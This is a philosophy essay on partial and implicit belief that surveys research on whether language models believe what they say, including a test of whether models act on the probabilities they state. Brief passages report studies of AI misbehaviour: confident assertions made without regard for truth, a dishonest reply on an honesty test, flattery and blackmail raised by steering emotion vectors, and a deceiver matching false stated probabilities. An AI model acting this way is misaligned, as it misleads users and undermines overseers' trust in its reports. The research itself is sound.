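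In Oswald and colleagues' analysis, IATs using pleasant and unpleasant words had an average correlation of .16 with how participants judged people, but IATs measuring stereotypes averaged only .03, based on fewer studies. A belief about intelligence is closer to a stereotype than to a like or dislike, so there is especially little support for using the IAT to find out whether someone believes what Juliet denies. We have reason to doubt that Juliet believes what she says because she misjudges essays, applicants and cashiers, and a low IAT score wouldn't cancel that evidence.

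### Changing the scores

If the associations behind IAT scores influence behaviour, changing them should change behaviour too. Forscher, Lai and colleagues examined this in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), using data from 492 studies and 87,418 participants. The procedures ranged from showing people admired members of a group to asking them to set a goal of responding without bias.

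Several procedures changed implicit measures slightly. Giving people a goal that worked against the bias reduced it by 0.29 standard deviations, and weakening the associations directly reduced it by 0.23. The effects on behaviour were mostly trivial, such as 0.10 standard deviations for weakening associations directly. Procedures that made people feel threatened had a larger effect on behaviour (0.39) but no clear effect on implicit measures, which suggests that they changed behaviour in some other way.

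Forscher and colleagues also tested whether the changes in implicit measures could account for the changes in behaviour. They found no evidence of this in the 63 samples with suitable data, but they caution that noisy measurements could have hidden a real connection. Only 17 samples overall, or 3 per cent, used procedures lasting more than one session, so the analysis provides little evidence about the effects of years of experience.

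A short exercise might also change how people perform on the test without changing whatever normally produces their reactions. For instance, people can lower their scores when told to fake them. The results therefore count against treating a change in score as proof that someone has given up a biased belief. They don't show that the expectations Juliet brings to class have no effect on her marking.

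### Barack Obama and implicit bias

Gendler's argument for the pro-judgment view depends on the claim that habitual reactions don't respond to evidence. One apparent counterexample comes from Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. In *The Obama effect*, Ashby Plant and colleagues reported much lower implicit bias among non-black participants than earlier studies had found at the same institutions. According to Pacific Standard's *On Race, 'Obama Effect' Cuts Two Ways*, they detected no anti-black bias in a group of 229 Wisconsin students, 80 per cent of them white. When students listed things they associated with black people, half mentioned Obama or another positive role model. Schwitzgebel cites the reported fall as a sign that implicit attitudes can respond to evidence.

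Much larger samples don't show such a fall. Schmidt and Nosek (2010), in *Implicit (and explicit) racial attitudes barely changed during Barack Obama's presidential campaign*, analysed results from 479,405 people, collected daily over two and a half years. The date of the test explained only 0.001 per cent of the variation in people's implicit attitudes. These attitudes didn't change substantially even when Obama won the Democratic nomination or the election.

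Schmidt and Axt's *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward African Americans and Barack Obama* (2016) extended the comparison to the end of 2015 with more than 2.2 million participants. After they adjusted for changes in who was taking the test, implicit bias had risen very slightly. The participants were volunteers on a website, and different people took the test each month, so these data can't rule out a brief change on particular campuses. But a large, lasting change across the country should have been visible.

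Laboratory studies of admired black figures have also found smaller effects on later testing. Schmidt and Axt describe an early experiment in which reading about these figures and disliked white ones reduced implicit bias by 0.82 standard deviations. Four later studies with over 1,500 participants found a reduction of only 0.13. In another experiment, practising with such examples reduced bias by 0.38 standard deviations at first, but by only 0.11 when people retook the test more than a day later.

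The Obama finding therefore only weakly supports the claim that implicit attitudes respond to evidence. But the larger studies don't show that these attitudes are unaffected by evidence, because one politician's success is little evidence about millions of other people. Someone with an ordinary, explicit belief that black people were on average less able could treat Obama as an exception and keep the belief. To test whether implicit attitudes respond to evidence, experimenters need to give people information that clearly bears on the attitude.

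### Whether implicit attitudes are beliefs

Neil Levy and Eric Mandelbaum disagree about what such experiments show. Levy accepts that implicit attitudes sometimes respond to reasons, but thinks they respond too unevenly, and support too few inferences, to be beliefs.

In several experiments, people's stated opinions disagreed with their reactions. In one, by Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji, participants learned that one imaginary group was good and another bad, then that the descriptions should be swapped. Their stated opinions reversed, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) changed much less. In another, by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan, some cartoon creatures started a pleasant sound and others stopped it. Participants said they preferred the creatures that started it, but on the IAT they also favoured the ones that stopped it, apparently because both had appeared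 with something pleasant. The reluctance to drink from a bottle labelled "not poison" is similar.

Mandelbaum thinks implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs with a sentence-like structure. He argues that if they were mere associations, the only way to change them would be to alter which things people experience together, and the strength of an argument would make no difference.

In one experiment he relies on, Bertram Gawronski, Eva Walther and Hartmut Blank first led participants to like or dislike certain people, then told them whom those people liked or disliked. Suppose you dislike Anna, and you learn that Anna dislikes Marta. If your mind only linked things that occur together, you should associate Marta with two bad things, Anna and the word "dislikes". Instead, participants' automatic responses to people in Marta's position were favourable, as if they had reasoned that an enemy's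 enemy is a friend. Mandelbaum also cites work by Pablo Briñol and colleagues in which strong arguments for hiring black professors changed IAT scores more than weak arguments did, when people thought carefully about the arguments.

The experiment about enemies is good evidence that at least some automatic evaluations involve more than simple association. But it concerned strangers whom participants had just heard about, and a bias absorbed over decades might work differently. Levy can also accept the result, because evaluations that respond only patchily to reasons still respond to some of them. Mandelbaum has to explain why a belief would persist after someone learns that it is false. He can say that the correction was stored in a different fragment of the mind, if there is independent evidence of such a fragment.

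Suppose an implicit attitude affected a person's response times but not their surprise, their inferences or their treatment of others. For a dispositionalist, the attitude would give that person very few of a believer's dispositions, whatever its structure.

*Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a bleaker possibility, that conscious thoughts are only images in the mind, often of sentences spoken silently, and all beliefs are unconscious. Jo, who unconsciously believes that black people are untrustworthy, would then have no conscious belief in equality to oppose it. But the post allows that such images can lead people to form related unconscious beliefs. If so, Jo's habit of telling herself that people deserve equal trust might produce an unconscious belief too, and she would again have conflicting beliefs.

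### Knowing without believing

In other experiments, ordinary people describe someone whose speech, knowledge and actions conflict. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) used five cases to challenge the standard view that anyone who knows P also believes it. Two of them resemble the stories of Ben and Juliet. The best-known of the five is about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam and learned that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603. In the exam she is short of time, panics and can't recall the date with any confidence. She writes "1603", feeling that she is just guessing.

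Most respondents said that Kate knew when Elizabeth died, but far fewer said that she believed Elizabeth died in 1603. This fits the distinction Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take from Ryle between knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Kate can produce the right answer, but she isn't disposed to assert it confidently or rely on it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and concludes that philosophers shouldn't assume, without argument, that knowledge requires belief.

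Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that respondents may have been thinking only of what was in Kate's mind during the exam. By "belief", philosophers who study knowledge usually mean a standing belief, which Kate could have even while panicking. When Rose and Schaffer worded their questions to bring out this meaning, people's answers fitted the standard view that knowledge requires belief.

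"Dispositional" has a weaker meaning here than in Schwitzgebel's account. In the weaker sense, Ben has a standing belief that the bridge is closed if the information is still somewhere in his mind. On Schwitzgebel's account, he doesn't fully believe it, because he lacks many of the dispositions typical of someone who does, as his drive to work shows. Respondents could consistently accept both descriptions.

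Wesley Buckwalter, David Rose and John Turri draw a similar distinction between thin and thick belief. Thin belief requires only representing something as true and storing that information. Thick belief requires more, such as endorsing the information or caring about it. They found that people were more willing to attribute belief in the disputed cases when asked whether the person thought so "at least on some level". They argue that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that people deny that Kate believes the date because they have thick belief in mind.

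The phrase "at least on some level" invites people to accept a very low standard, so it may not simply reveal a meaning they already had in mind. The distinction also works better for Kate and Ben than for Juliet. Juliet endorses racial equality and cares about it, so she seems to have the extra ingredients of thick belief. But she lacks something more basic, the ordinary expectation that a black student is as likely as anyone else to write an excellent essay.

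### Beliefs about facts and beliefs about allegiance

People also seem to distinguish beliefs by the purposes they serve. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) describe Jane and Jack, who both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied research on American politics and uses her belief to predict how markets will behave. Jack's belief expresses his political identity and shows his friends whose side he is on. We would expect Jane to change her mind more readily than Jack if the evidence changed.

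In three studies with 1,843 American adults, Vesga and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction by looking for three differences in how participants described a belief.

- **Probability:** It sounds natural to say that Jane thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a Republican win, whereas Jack simply believes it.
- **Choice:** Jane might decide to look into who will win, but Jack might decide to believe that a Republican will.
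- **Wording:** "Thinks" suits Jane better, and "believes" suits Jack.

All three differences appeared reliably, even when the two believers held the same belief with the same certainty. The kind of belief participants attributed to a person also affected their predictions about that person's values and behaviour. These results are direct evidence about how people understand one another's minds but, as Vesga and colleagues acknowledge, only indirect evidence for the claim in Van Leeuwen's account of religious credence that minds contain different kinds of belief. People might instead be drawing a useful distinction between two ways of using the same kind of state.

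The difference in wording may help explain the answers about Kate. If "believes" suggests commitment or allegiance, it is an odd word to use about the date of a queen's death. Researchers could check this by asking some respondents whether Kate *believes* that Elizabeth died in 1603 and others whether she *thinks* so. The same change might matter even more for Juliet. People might well agree that she believes in racial equality, which sounds like a question about her commitments, but deny that she thinks her black students are as clever as the rest of the class.

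## What it would take for a language model to believe what it says

People who disagree about whether Kate believes that Elizabeth died in 1603 all assume that Kate judges some things to be true, but we can't assume this about a language model. A sincere report has to match what the speaker judges true at the time, so a system that judges nothing can't make one, however accurate its statements are.

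### Statements with no judgement behind them

A sentence can be true or false even if nobody means it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' outputs express propositions, without assuming that chatbots assert anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that the outputs are meaningful only within a kind of fiction, because they are produced without any intention to communicate. On either view, a driver who reads "the bridge is closed" on a chatbot's screen might do well to heed it, but wouldn't have to treat it as a sincere report.

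Sometimes a model seems to be repeating wording it learned in training. In one study, when asked what made it anxious, a GPT model described public speaking, with a racing heart and sweating palms. The model has no heart or palms, as Berger and Dung (2026) point out in *Mask or Mind?*. People often write about stage fright in these terms, which is enough to explain the answer.

A model's answers may also be geared towards pleasing people. Developers train assistants partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like confident answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this can produce assertions made without regard for truth, such as "The meeting is at 3 PM" from a model with no access to a calendar. Such a model needn't be lying, since it may have no view about the meeting to hide.

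Models' judgements reflect something of what assertion requires. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences like Moore's "It's raining but I don't believe that it is." In some prompts, a speaker, Robin, asserted such a sentence. In others, she read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added, as her own comment, that she didn't believe it. On average, acceptance was 53 percentage points higher when Robin was reading if the models reasoned before answering, and 40 points higher if they didn't.

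So most of the models could distinguish asserting from reciting. But what they inferred about Robin's state of mind often didn't match what they would say in that state, and their written reasoning often applied a remembered rule about the paradox. Some models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. This doesn't rule out sincere reports by models, since a philosophy student can learn the paradox the same way and still be sincere. But it does make a model's fluent account of sincerity poor evidence that the model is sincere.

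### New beliefs and new roles

A model's statements can also change completely with its instructions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a prompt from an honesty test called MASK, in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents and the President asks about a breach after an incident. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure. This would count as dishonest on the test, but the reply also described the agent snapping to attention, as a short story might. When the researchers told models in such scenarios that they could stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the character.

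A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another AI model. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to give up the identity, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. They doubt that Gemini was just obeying an instruction, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

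A model's beliefs should change in response to evidence, whereas a role it is playing should end when someone says that the game is over. Suppose one user tells a model that the council has closed the bridge, and another asks it to write a story in which the bridge is closed. Saying "the story is finished" should affect only the second conversation. A notice that the bridge has reopened should change what the model tells the first user, but the story can continue.

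Gemini's behaviour as Qwen fits the pattern for belief fairly well. But prompts resembling "jailbreaks", which are designed to get around a model's training, could also make it drop the identity, and these needn't contain any evidence. Gemini might also treat "you are Qwen" as a standing rule about how to introduce itself. It would help to know whether the supposed belief affected other answers, such as those about which company had trained it or what it could do.

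Berger and Dung explain that role-play is hard to rule out because a model that plays a character well will behave like someone with that character's beliefs in most situations. Looking inside the model may not settle the matter, since a representation of "the bridge is closed" could be part of its picture of what the character believes. They also criticise researchers for using "role-play" for several different ideas. Some mean that everything a model outputs simulates a character, while others mean that a model with aims of its own sometimes plays along with a fiction. It makes sense to ask what the model believes when it isn't playing only on the second reading.

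### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel proposes a way to describe models without first deciding whether they are conscious. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. The asterisk means that the term implies nothing about consciousness. He lists five conditions for language models, which the table applies to the proposition that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

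| Condition for a belief* that P | What it requires in the case of cobalt |
|---|---|
| The model consistently outputs P when asked about it directly | It answers "cobalt" whenever someone asks which element is two places to the right of manganese |
| It frequently outputs P, or text that fits P, when P is relevant to something else | It puts cobalt in the right place when listing the metals from manganese to copper |
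| It rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what obviously follows from P | It doesn't say that the element is iron or that it has no idea |
| It commonly draws conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to its output | Given that manganese has atomic number 25, it works out that cobalt's is 27 |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless evidence against P comes up | It keeps to "cobalt" when a user objects without giving a reason |

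The conditions help distinguish belief from other explanations of a model's output. A model that has only memorised a sentence will tend to fail when it has to use it in a list or a calculation. A model that outputs whatever pleases the user will drop the claim when the user merely disagrees. A model that is playing a role will drop the claim when the role ends, although the end of the role is no evidence against the claim. But a model that never left its role could meet all five conditions, so having a belief* does not prove that a model is sincere.

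On 11 March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. It first answered iron, then worked out the correct atomic number, 27, but said that this was iron too. It then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it simply got the answer right or wrong. ChatGPT 4.5 was similarly inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that models generally did not meet the conditions, though they did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

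That verdict describes the systems of March 2025, which much newer ones have since replaced. Later tests, described below, give a better idea of how consistent models are and whether they act on what they state. The conditions don't depend on any particular model. They are deliberately vague, and Schwitzgebel recommends attributing a belief* whenever the match is good enough for the purpose. For example, a student who wants help with a chemistry quiz needs less stability from a model than a laboratory that lets it order materials.

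The idea extends easily to robots. Suppose a nursing robot stores pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. If the robot returns to the drawer at the right time, tells a colleague that the pills are there, and starts a search when it finds the drawer empty, we can naturally explain its behaviour by saying that it thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk and speak of robots' beliefs without qualification.

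### Imitation, representation and interpretation

Sceptics doubt that any amount of fluent text shows belief. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns in human writing without understanding it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) divides the sceptics' arguments into two groups. Some arguments concern fragile performance, such as a model that answers a question correctly but fails on a slightly reworded version. Others concern causal history, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives an example. We don't suppose that an animal behaves as if in pain because it has imitated other animals in pain, but models do learn to sound like people by imitating them.

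Fragile performance doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. Models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception. People also make odd mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

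The argument from imitation is harder to answer, because imitation can explain the text without belief. But imitating people well may require keeping track of what they are writing about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) illustrate this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The researchers also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it played equally well in those, so it hadn't just memorised games.

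Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet philosophers' main conditions for representing the world. Their internal states carry information about it, affect what they output, take part in reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection through training. This is a strong reply to the claim that models contain only patterns of words. But representing something is not the same as believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have representations but argues that beliefs have their own standards of correctness. If a model's internal state serves only to predict that the next word in a sentence about a bridge will be "closed", the state is correct when that word comes next, even if the bridge is open.

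Tests on Othello can't show whether a model tracks the truth or only what helps it predict the next move, because an accurate picture of the board is also the best guide to that move. In human writing the two can differ, because people often write things that are false. A better test would use subjects on which many people are mistaken. It would check whether a model's internal states matched the facts or the popular error, and which of the two guided its plans.

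Goldstein and Levinstein agree that belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as representation, and they leave open whether models have these dispositions. The best evidence comes from coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a task into parts, write code, test it and revise the plan when something fails. We can easily explain this behaviour by saying, for example, that an agent believes a certain file contains the bug.

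They also describe three complications: an agent's goals come from its user, each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's training, standing instructions and user's request may conflict. The source of the goals seems the least serious for belief, since an employee who follows a manager's orders still has beliefs about where the files are. Conflicting influences matter more, because they could make an agent rely on P in one task and ignore it in the next.

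Interpretationists decide whether a model has beliefs and desires mainly by asking whether attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, and less by looking at what is inside it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this test to cases where a model uses a new name for something its training text never mentioned. Beliefs and intentions explain such cases well, and for an interpretationist this is direct evidence that the model has them. Someone only partly convinced by interpretationism should still become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs.

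Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the same standard but makes a weaker claim. A system quasi-believes P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. An assistant that keeps routing delivery vans away from the bridge and warns drivers about it quasi-believes that the bridge is closed, and people can discuss what it will do next without settling whether it has a mind. Berger and Dung report that Chalmers also distinguishes playing a character from "realising" one, which means having the character's mental states, or at least quasi versions of them. A model that never dropped the character would realise it. Nobody has said exactly how long a character must last, or what pressure it must withstand.

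*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. That seems right if we want to know whether a model is sincere, or whether anything can go well or badly for it. The question matters less for predicting behaviour, as when a dispatcher wants to know which road the vans will take.

Quasi-belief and belief* will usually apply to the same systems. But Chalmers doesn't say whether being interpretable as a believer is enough for belief, while Schwitzgebel identifies conscious experience as what a system with beliefs* might lack.

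### Whether belief requires experience

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish narrow from wide dispositionalism. On the narrow view, to believe P is to be disposed to act and think in certain ways. The wide view also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Ruth Marcus and Robert Stalnaker hold narrow views, and Schwitzgebel holds a wide one.

The difference matters for the AI characters in Smallville, a simulated town. Each character combines a language model with a written record of what it has observed. A designer gave one character the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for such a character's belief is a sentence in its record. On a narrow account, the character has the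 belief if the sentence guides what it says, infers and does in the right way.

Schwitzgebel would call the same character an in-between believer at best, unless it is conscious. Without consciousness, it might behave in all the right ways, but it would never feel surprised when a guest failed to arrive or say silently to itself that the party was on the 14th. He expects experts to become more divided about whether AI systems are conscious, and doubts that science will soon settle the question.

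Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for the narrow view by imagining that intelligent aliens visit us. We could apparently learn what the aliens believed while still unsure whether they were conscious. This is a reason to doubt that belief requires experience, but not a decisive one. We might be confident about the aliens' beliefs only because we assume that creatures who travel, argue and make plans also have experiences. If we found out that the aliens had no experiences, some people would probably want to stop saying that they had beliefs.

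Schwitzgebel replies with a different sort of case, in which someone always says that plaid dungarees are hideous and refuses to wear them, but secretly delights in seeing them. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous. He argues that our concept of belief should include both private reactions and behaviour, because we care about both. The example shows that *contrary* experiences count against a belief, but it is less clear that having no experiences counts against it in the same way. Schwitzgebel accepts that intuitions about such cases probably differ.

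If he is right, a nonconscious model is an in-between believer for a different reason from Juliet. Her responses to race and intelligence conflict with one another, but her belief that Paris is in France may be complete. The model would lack the phenomenal part of every belief, including those that guide its behaviour perfectly. Calling it an in-between believer therefore doesn't help us judge whether it is more reliable on Paris or on cobalt. We can still use the conditions for belief* to judge that, whichever kind of dispositionalism is correct.

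### Emotion-like states

Models may have something that functions partly like a believer's emotional reactions, such as surprise at seeing cars cross a bridge they thought was closed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion.

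They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, 64 in all, and scored each activity with the Elo system that chess players use. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15 per cent with "hostile" strengthened. The vectors also affected how often the model flattered users or, in test scenarios, resorted to blackmail.

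So these states influence choices, as emotions do, but it is less clear whose emotions they are. A vector can become active because a user is frightened or because a character in a story is. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that recorded the assistant's own emotional state, although the model could track one by looking back over the conversation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) asks whether the vectors serve the purposes that emotions serve in living things. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model could have inherited the links between fear, anger and joy from human writing without having any emotions itself. Evidence that a model has emotions of its own would have to depend on that model's history.

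We could apply this standard to belief. Suppose a model has read the council's notice and told three drivers that the bridge is closed, and then receives a report of a van crossing it. Researchers could compare how active the "surprised" vector is here with how active it is in a conversation where only the user thought the bridge was closed, and the model had good evidence that it was open. If the vector were equally active in both, it would probably be representing that somebody had reason to be surprised. If it were much more active when the report contradicted the model's own information, and made the model more likely to check the notice again, it would play some of the role that surprise plays in a believer.

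Even that result wouldn't show that the model felt anything. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does, and a state can affect behaviour without being a conscious experience. An emotion vector might therefore stand in for a belief's affective profile on a narrow account. On a wide account, it could replace only the outward and cognitive parts of the reaction, such as the start an onlooker can see, and the felt surprise would still be missing.

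### Weights, conversations and personas

Suppose a user pastes the council's notice into a chat, and the assistant tells her that the bridge is closed. At the same moment, it tells another user, who hasn't mentioned the notice, that the bridge is open. This could be one believer contradicting itself or two believers with different information, depending on what we count as the believer.

One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's lasting representations are in its weights, while the temporary activity that a prompt produces is more like an occurrent belief. Information about Paris is available in every conversation, so the weights are a natural place to look for it. But the weights can't explain why the assistant now tells one user that the bridge is closed, because the notice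 didn't change them.

Fixed weights also raise a problem about evidence, because Helton holds that a belief must be capable of revision, and the weights don't respond to anything a user says. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still learn within a conversation, so it might have occurrent beliefs even if it has no dispositional ones. But if an "occurrent belief" is only a passing judgement, they concede that the model has no standing beliefs. A better answer may be that the conversation supplies the standing belief, since the notice stays in the text that the model processes before each reply and can keep guiding its answers until someone corrects it.

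Chalmers similarly argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, which he calls a thread, and not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A thread can move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many computers around the world. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a chat persists in the way a companion would. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the written record connecting them. His objection is stronger against the claim that a thread is a lasting friend than against the claim that it has a belief about a bridge, because a record that reliably guides each reply may be enough for the belief.

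A third candidate is the persona, the character the model presents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that users interact with an "Assistant" who is something like a character in a story the model generates. Training on human text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines this one. The Assistant's typical opinions could then appear in millions of conversations at once.

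Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think that the characters language models produce in chats may really have beliefs, because attributing beliefs to a character is the most efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. They contrast this with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one of them as a ruthless queen. We could predict some of the game from the queen's supposed beliefs, but the players' own minds explain it better, so we needn't suppose that the queen has a mind too. A chat character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, so several models could take turns producing it.

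Their case depends on interpretationism, which they assume for the sake of argument, and on the model's own beliefs not providing a better explanation. If the model believed that the bridge was closed and was voicing an assistant who agreed, the assistant, like the queen, might not need a mind of its own.

These candidates suit different propositions. The belief that Paris is the capital of France may belong to the model's weights, the belief that the bridge is closed to one conversation, and the belief "I am Qwen" to a persona that a prompt created. The choice of candidate also affects which cases count as divided. The two users got different answers about the bridge because only one supplied the notice. This is no more a conflict than if Ben knows about the closure and a colleague doesn't. If both users had supplied the same notice and still got opposite answers, each conversation might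 be consistent, but the model would have no stable disposition to treat such a notice as evidence.

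## Tests of whether language models act on the beliefs they state

Suppose a model reads a report about the bridge and says there is a 60 per cent chance that it is closed. A user then offers the model a bet that wins 2 points if the bridge is closed and loses 1 point if it is open. Accepting gains 0.8 points on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), and declining gains nothing. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average, should therefore accept, as it should at any probability above one third, where the average gain is zero.

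A model that declines the bet seems not to act on its own estimate, but perhaps it dislikes losses or gambling. As with Geronimo and his aunt's train, we can't connect a belief to a choice without knowing what the chooser wants. Economists who study people's beliefs often pay for good bets and assume that people want the money, whereas we can't assume that a model wants points.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by asking whether any set of preferences could reconcile a model's choices with the probabilities it states.

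### Two conditions on a stated probability

In their test, the researchers show a model a patient's details and ask how likely the patient is to have a certain condition. They show it the same details in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and ask it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Only the researchers know which patients have the condition.

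The first condition is that the stated probability should contain all the information about the outcome that the model's choices reveal. Write p for the probability the model states, a for its choice, and θ for the truth about the patient (1 for ill, 0 for well). The condition is then:

a ⊥ θ | p

This means a and θ are independent given p. Once we know the probability the model stated, knowing its choice should not help us further in predicting whether the patient is ill.

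Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 are ill, the rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so the diagnoses add no information to the stated figure. If 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 are ill, the model was using information that its "30 per cent" left out. Kate in the history exam may be a human example, since she thinks she is guessing, but answers like hers would probably be right more often than guesses.

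The second condition is that choices should shift systematically with the stated probability. Let q_a(p) be how often the model makes choice a when it states p, and let d_a be how much better that choice is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Then for any two stated probabilities p < p′, adding up over the available choices:

Σ q_a(p) · d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) · d_a

As the stated risk rises, the model should move toward the choices that suit an ill patient. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. If the model diagnoses 10 per cent of the time, defers 30 per cent and rules out 60 per cent when it states a risk of 20 per cent, its average d is 0.25. If those shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent when it states a risk of 70 per cent, the average is 0.75. Nobody knows the values of d for a real model, so the researchers look for any values that make the average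 rise from each group of patients to the next as the stated risk increases. A model fails only if no such values exist.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together cover everything this kind of test can establish. Both hold if and only if some roughly rational agent who really held the stated probabilities would have behaved as the model did. "Roughly rational" is defined broadly enough to include agents that choose partly at random or lean toward a default.

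The researchers tested four models on 200 patients in each of four settings. Two settings used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used networks of probabilities that a paediatric expert had drawn up for children with a fever or persistent crying. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first condition. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability together with the model's choice. The table gives the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the prediction error. A negative figure means the predictions got slightly worse.

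| Setting | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

So the stated probabilities left out some of what guided the choices, but for the stronger models the omission was small except in heart disease. Results were better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction, and in six more the data were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, narrowly failed the condition.

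Llama's results on crying show that a model can meet one condition well and another badly. Its choices tracked its stated probabilities more strongly than in any other combination, but by one measure they also revealed the most information that those probabilities left out. A stated probability can therefore guide a model's choices and still be a poor summary of what the model has picked up about the patient.

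Meeting both conditions wouldn't prove that a model believed what it stated, because a sophisticated deceiver could state false probabilities and act to match them. It also wouldn't show that the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model estimates that 40 per cent of patients like this one exercise, and puts the risk at 10 per cent for those who do and 20 per cent for those who don't, its overall figure should be 16 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that models' overall figures were often far off, including those of models that did well on the other tests. People can also act on inconsistent beliefs, as David Lewis presumably did when he walked around Princeton.

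### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Any single answer, whether a number or a choice, might be a slip, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer as noisy evidence of a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They ask whether one value of z for each case is enough to predict everything the model says and chooses about that case.

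The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

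Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number or in multiple-choice form. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule, and the researchers worded each rule in three ways:

- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- **Costs:** missing a case of the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.
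- **Bet:** accepting wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

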